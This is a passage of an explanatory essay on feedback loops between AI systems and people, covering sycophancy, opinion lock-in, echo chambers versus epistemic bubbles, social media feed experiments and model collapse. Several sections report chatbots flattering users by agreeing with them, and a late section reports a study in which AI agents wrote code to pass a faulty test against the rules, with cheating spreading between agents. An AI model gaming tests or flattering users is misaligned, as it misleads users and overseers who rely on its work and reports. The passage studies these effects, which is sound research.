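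The team also simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted another copy. They took it to be an expert, but it had formed its opinion by reading theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic ended up near 0.1 or 0.9.

The simulation shows that such a loop can end in agreement on an extreme view, but not that people would behave the same way. The agents received no new evidence, and all of them ran on one model, whose biases may have moved them towards the same answer. Repeating the simulation with an adviser that ignored the group's opinions would show how much the feedback contributed.

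### What changed after new GPT versions

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. It contains about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under broader ones. Users' messages counted as varied if their concepts came from widely separated branches. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

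Over the year, this measure fell for conversations with GPT-4 but rose for those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger evidence comes from three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these models. The trend in the main measure turned downwards each time. The abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops", but the statistical method tests for a change in the trend's slope, which can happen without an immediate drop.

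New users with narrower interests could produce the same pattern, so the team also followed the most active 1 per cent of users. After updates, these users' messages became less varied on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

A new version can affect what people write without having learned from earlier users. It may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it more of those. Reinforcement learning may have made its answers less varied, which could narrow the range of follow-up questions. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 140,000 chat sessions and found that people settle early into ways of writing to a chatbot but reorganise them in response to new versions. The study had only three dates to compare, so an election or the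 start of a school term could also have affected the result.

Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why the declines occurred. Their data also contain no direct information about training. They assume that each new version had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, and that WildChat's users resembled ChatGPT's users in general. To test the role of training, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one on text from people who had used an earlier chatbot and one on text from people who hadn't. Randomly assigning new users to the two models would then show whether the difference in training affected those users.

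### Two routes back into training

Users' ratings can reinforce sycophancy more directly. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were 13 per cent more willing to use the same source again. A developer who trains on such ratings will reward agreement, which can make later models more sycophantic even if no user has changed their mind. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, but they didn't test it by training a model on their participants' ratings.

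The other route is through published text. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and that about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases was AI-assisted by late that year. Some of that text probably ends up in training data, but the figures don't show how often a chatbot changed the writer's view, or whether that view affected the next model.

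### Ways to weaken the loop

Developers can learn more from ratings if they let people choose between replies that really differ. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. People differed widely in whether they preferred replies that favoured traditional or secular values, and security or self-expression. Almost all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores.

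This affects later training because developers usually ask people to choose from a few sampled answers. When the team sampled four answers independently, only 15 per cent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. When they instead asked a model for four answers "that represent diverse values", 60 per cent did. Four training methods learned people's differing preferences better from answers generated this way, and using the prompt with a single model worked better than ordinary sampling from 21 models. The prompt doesn't remove the incentive for sycophancy, because many people may still choose an answer that flatters them.

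Labelling a reply as AI-written probably won't be enough to stop it from swaying users. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies affected people's judgement about equally whether participants thought the author was a person or an AI, even though they trusted the AI less. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, an AI label increased the influence of the answers, perhaps because people expected a machine to be good at the task.

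Models can also be trained not to count the same evidence twice. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this in a simulated loop. Each of three rounds added to the context one report from the AI and up to three from simulated people who were only repeating what they had heard. Models trained to consider where a report came from drifted less and made smaller errors, with average reductions of 65 to 77 per cent for a Qwen model and 79 to 91 per cent for a Phi model. This training targets the double counting that causes lock-in in the formal model. In real conversations, however, users rarely say where they got an opinion, and may not remember that it came from a chatbot.

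## When the comparison with social echo chambers helps and when it misleads

People use "echo chamber" for almost any closed circle of agreement, and many now apply it to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with its user. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that the term mixes up two problems that need different solutions. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear other voices, while people in an echo chamber may hear them but have learned to distrust them.

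### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Bubbles can form without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all experts on opera, ballet and contemporary art. The friends are reliable on those subjects, but a person who gets all their news from them could miss that their country is sliding into fascism. Telling that person would usually be enough to fix this.

A bubble can also make people too confident. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads more copies of the same newspaper and treats each as further evidence that the headline is true. A dieter who takes advice only from people who already believe in the diet makes a similar mistake. Those advisers may have reached their views independently, but the dieter's way of choosing them guaranteed that they would agree.

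Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders. Membership requires accepting certain core beliefs, including reasons to distrust outsiders. The group often predicts that outsiders will contradict it, so each contradiction seems to prove the group right.

The same criticism can weaken one person's belief and strengthen another's, even when both reason correctly from what they expect. Suppose two people each give a conspiracy theory a 50 per cent chance of being true, and then an outsider denies it. The first person expects outsiders to deny a false theory 90 per cent of the time and a true one 20 per cent of the time, so her belief falls to 18 per cent. The second has learned to expect outsiders to cover up the truth. He thinks they would deny a true theory 95 per cent of the time and a false one only 50 per cent of the time,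 so his belief rises to 66 per cent.

Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, a theory that a pizza restaurant was the centre of a child trafficking ring. A believer went there with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of the online forum that had spread the theory decided he was a paid actor.

Distrust of outsiders is sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people. Philosophers also disagree about whether bubbles can be good for their members. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that bubbles and echo chambers always harm people's ability to know things, so anyone inside one should try to leave.

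### How common echo chambers are on social media

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 quantitative studies of social media and counted 76 that supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support.

The disagreement comes partly from what the studies measured. Studies that mapped who follows or reposts whom often found clusters of like-minded users. Surveys that also covered newspapers and television usually didn't find people cut off from other views. Both findings can be right, since someone may repost only political allies on Twitter and still watch a news programme that contradicts them.

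Neither supporting nor sceptical studies usually measure distrust. Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for bubbles too, and they found little research on how groups avoid or discredit outsiders. The 76 supporting studies are therefore mainly evidence of like-minded clusters. Nguyen makes the same objection to sceptical studies, such as one that found that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites. That is evidence against bubbles, but people can regularly read a site they distrust.

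The most complete figures on what people see come from Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They used Facebook's estimates of political leaning to classify the friends, pages and groups in US adults' feeds in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from sources with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. But political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw, so friends' posts about other things probably made up much of the like-minded content.

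### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Nyhan and colleagues also ran a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 US election. For a randomly chosen half, they moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feed, which reduced the share of such content from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and politically neutral sources made up the rest of the difference.

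The change had no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they did see.

Two other experiments from the same collaboration with Meta, Facebook's owner, had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other showed posts in order of time instead of ranking them by algorithm. Neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* Ordering by time also changed more than the balance of opinion, since *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people saw more political and untrustworthy content and spent much less time on the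 platforms.

These results don't show that feeds have no influence, because the participants had already used the platforms for years. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Switching it off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect.

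A likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was gone. This resembles the lock-in described in the first section, where removing the cause of a change doesn't reverse it. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have been different kinds of people.

The average shift on X was in one direction, which fits better with the influence of the posts that the algorithm promoted than with an amplified echo of users' own views. Such an echo should have moved liberals and conservatives apart, but Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in hostility between supporters of the two parties.

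Hostile content may matter more than like-minded content. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Northeastern Global News reports that people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt about two points cooler. The effect is small and the experiment was short, but the result fits Nguyen's view that people's attitude towards outsiders matters more than how often they encounter them.

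### Five tests for the comparison

The distinction between bubbles and echo chambers suggests five questions to ask about a loop in an AI system:

- **Does the output return as input?** If it doesn't, there is no feedback loop, even if the outputs are all alike.
- **Does the return amplify what was already strong?** Feedback can also fade or merely pass errors along.
- **Is correction shut out?** Something may block it, or it may simply never arrive.
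- **Are there separate agents with beliefs of their own?** Agreement is only informative if the other side could have disagreed.
- **Are outsiders distrusted?** This is what separates an echo chamber from a bubble.

The table applies these questions to five of the loops from earlier sections.

| Loop | Output returns? | Return amplifies? | Correction shut out? | Separate agents with beliefs? | Outsiders distrusted? |
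|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | Yes, in the context | Yes, up to a limit | Often, under greedy decoding | No | No |
| Reward-based narrowing | Yes, through training | Yes, for answers that score well | No, the score corrects wrong answers | No | No |
| Model collapse | Yes, as training data | Not always; errors can simply add up | Yes, if no outside data enters | No | No |
| Conversations between models | Yes, as messages | Sometimes | None arrives, but nothing blocks it | Disputed | No sign of it |
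| Chatbots with users | Yes, through the user's next message | In some experiments | Sometimes | Yes, the user | Possible, but hardly tested |

### Loops without members

A model repeating the same sentence is a clear case of self-reinforcing output, but a poor match for an echo chamber. The model repeats the sentence because the alternatives have lower probabilities, not because members of a group agree with one another or because it rejects other sentences based on their source. If a model is stuck on "I love oranges", an article about the drawbacks of oranges would help no more than any other text that makes a different next token more likely. Random sampling or different training would help more than an opposing opinion.

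The same objection applies to Drake's claim about neural howlround, where "echo chamber" referred to over-reinforced pathways inside one network, because a pathway has no opinions and can't distrust anyone.

The title of Zhao and colleagues' paper on reinforcement learning, *Echo Chamber*, fits better, but only partly. Their models' outputs shaped later training, and one answer format displaced the others. But a program also compared each final answer with the correct one, which gave the training an outside check that social echo chambers usually lack.

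The resemblance is strongest when two answers are equally correct but the rarer one becomes even less common. This is more like a bubble, where other views are left out, than an echo chamber, where they are discredited. The remedies, such as a stronger KL penalty or a reward for rare answers, also have little to do with hearing from outsiders.

### Model collapse as a bubble

Model collapse most resembles a bubble. When a rare word drops out of the training data, nothing marks it as unreliable. If developers restore the original text or add new human writing, the model learns from it as readily as from any other text, whereas members of an echo chamber would discount outside information because of its source.

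People in a bubble can still look for other sources themselves, whereas a model depends on its developers to choose its training data. Model collapse also differs from a human bubble because its errors can build up without amplification, as in the bell-curve example.

A training process could become more like an echo chamber if an old model chose the data for the new one and rejected any text to which it assigned a low probability. As the models narrowed, the filter would reject more human writing with rare words and unusual styles, and so exclude the outside data that could correct them. This would have much the same effect as distrust of outsiders in a social echo chamber, though the filter involves no beliefs about outsiders. Developers could detect the problem by tracking how much known human text the filter rejects in each generation.

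### When models talk to each other

Two chatbots in conversation look more like a social group. Each responds to what the other writes, and in Ko and Geiping's debates the replies became much more agreeable over time. But it is doubtful that two copies of one model count as separate participants. They have the same weights and differ only in the text they have been given, so their agreement adds little evidence. Different models can also share training data and tend to give the same answers, which makes their agreement less informative than it seems.

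Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but the comparison with echo chambers fails even if they do. In the free conversations between copies of Claude, no outsider tried to join, and neither copy gave the other reasons to distrust outsiders. The conversations lacked outside input, as a bubble does. An experimenter could insert a sceptical message from a third party and see how the copies responded. The result would suggest an echo chamber only if they became more committed to their theme, rather than taking the message seriously or ignoring it.

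### A chatbot and its user

The comparison is most useful for chatbots and their users, because users have beliefs and can come to distrust people. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from United Nations University, applies the term "echo chamber" to the findings on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues and by Chandra and colleagues. It also describes the chatbot as a mirror, which is closer to what those studies examined. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user was in a bubble rather than an echo chamber, because contrary evidence could still change her mind.

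Personalisation may make such bubbles narrower. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that tested five models using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Models often agreed more with users when they had information about them, and for three of the five the largest increase came from a condensed profile of the kind a chatbot's memory feature might store. One model showed no significant change. Users' own questions can also narrow the answers they get. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research on AI search in which people saw a more selective range of views, and ended up with more polarised opinions, even when the underlying model was neutral.

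The philosopher Lucy Osler goes further in an interview excerpted by Longreads, comparing a personalised chatbot to a cult that its user carries around. Nguyen also uses cults as a comparison, but because they teach members to distrust everyone outside. A chatbot could do this, for instance by telling a user that her family doesn't understand her and only wants to control her, but it can also agree with her without saying anything of the kind.

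The experiments in the previous section measured how sure people were that they were right and whether they would apologise, but not whether they had come to distrust others. A better test would randomly assign people to an agreeable or an impartial chatbot, then give everyone the same advice from a friend or an expert. If those who used the agreeable chatbot gave the advice less weight, the chatbot would have reduced their trust in outsiders. If the advice made them more certain that they had been right, the term "echo chamber" would be justified.

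The distinction also matters for the lock-in hypothesis. The double counting in its formal model is the newspaper mistake on a large scale, and it can lead a group to settle on a false answer even when nobody distrusts anyone.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

The closest social parallel so far comes from groups of AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were not allowed to write code just to pass the test, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule against writing such code.

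To see whether cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on one OpenAI model. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid scripted one agent in each network to cheat every time and 64 to submit honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. That is an average increase of about 40 per cent per round, so the gain was above one. Only six agents, about 3 per cent of the 191 that weren't scripted, could see the planted agent's code directly, so others must have begun cheating without its example. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test was enough to make 14 per cent of agents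 cheat.

Cheating neighbours in the networks mostly weren't assigned at random, so exposure may not explain the whole gap between 44 and 2 per cent. Vaid's controlled comparisons are stronger evidence. Adding one cheat labelled "accepted" to the record that agents could read raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9 to 86 per cent.

This feedback loop between separate agents is contagion, not an echo chamber, because the agents responded to dissent. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without the warnings. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Members of an echo chamber would have dismissed the warnings or taken them as proof that the cheater was right.

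An agent can also copy a cheat without approving of it. The cheater's code passes a test that no correct solution can pass, so it provides a method as well as an example. This may be why 59 of 172 agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. Cheating in the networks also stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule.

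Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. The agents seem to have given an official decision more weight than a teammate's objection, which isn't the same as distrusting the teammate. Vaid could test for distrust by telling some agents in advance that saboteurs would post false warnings. If a warning then increased cheating, the group would be responding to criticism in the way that defines an echo chamber.

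Vaid's comparison is with research on social norms, which finds that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. This explains the importance of the label better than "echo chamber" does, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Using model collapse to think about people

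The philosophers John Basl and Omri Leshem reverse the comparison in *Breaking ChatGPT to fix Echo Chambers?*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. They suggest that model collapse could help explain how human groups go wrong. A learning algorithm treats its training data as the truth and finds the patterns that fit it best. If the data are bad, the algorithm can work perfectly and still produce a bad model. People who try to fit new evidence to firmly held beliefs may go wrong in a similar way, even if nobody sets out to deceive them.

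This also leads Basl and Leshem to suggest that researchers might learn how much bad information a community can tolerate by measuring how much synthetic data a model can tolerate. They also suggest that bubbles may be "ephemeral". Nguyen holds that new information easily bursts a bubble, but living in one for long enough might damage people's ability to judge evidence, and new information would then no longer help.

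Ordinary model collapse only weakly supports that second idea, since fresh data does help a collapsed model. A better parallel is Zhang and Chen's gene-screening experiment, where real answers couldn't make up for the useful genes that screening had already removed. The damage had moved from the data to the method of selecting it, much as Basl and Leshem suggest it might in people.

They also see a parallel between retraining a model from scratch and the "social epistemic reboot", Nguyen's proposed escape from an echo chamber. Nguyen argues that someone raised in an echo chamber judges every later source by what they learned first, so the order in which evidence arrived has too much influence. To escape, the person would have to suspend all their beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again by giving every source a fair hearing. Retraining on a mix of old and new data removes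 the effect of order, but it gives bad data the same weight as good data, so a model retrained on a mostly synthetic collection could collapse again.

Retraining also leaves out the trust in an outsider that Nguyen thinks starts a reboot, because a model has no such relationship with the people who supply its data. Trust had this effect on Derek Black, who grew up in a neo-Nazi family and became a prominent white nationalist as a teenager. Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student at his college, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners, and Black gradually came to trust him. Over several years, Black abandoned the movement and rebuilt his view of the world.

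A broader objection is that human societies aren't closed loops. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that people and institutions choose which AI output to keep. People can also notice when copied information doesn't work. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) starts from Rogers' paradox, a puzzle in the theory of social learning. Copying takes little effort, but a population that copies more may end up no better off, because fewer people gather new information. The paper cites work by Collins and colleagues in which the paradox disappears if people can relearn something for themselves after copying fails. A model in a closed training loop can't relearn things for itself in this way.

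Basl and Leshem accept that their analogy needs refinement and say they aren't claiming people are just language models. Researchers can use measurements of model collapse to decide what to look for in human groups, but they can't infer how much misinformation is safe for a town from how much synthetic data is safe for a model, which itself varies between models.

Other writers use the term "knowledge collapse" for a loss of human knowledge itself. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) takes the term from Peterson, who uses it to mean a gradual narrowing of the knowledge people can access as they rely on AI. This is a society-wide bubble, because the missing views are harder to find but nobody has discredited them.

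The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe a different mechanism. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI agents do the work instead, those contributions stop and the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that their model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge of its own, and that its results depend on how much less effort people make when AI helps them, which hasn't been measured. It does cite a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. This doesn't prove that programmers know less, because they may be getting good answers in private. But it would leave later models with less new human writing to learn from, and such outside data limits model collapse.
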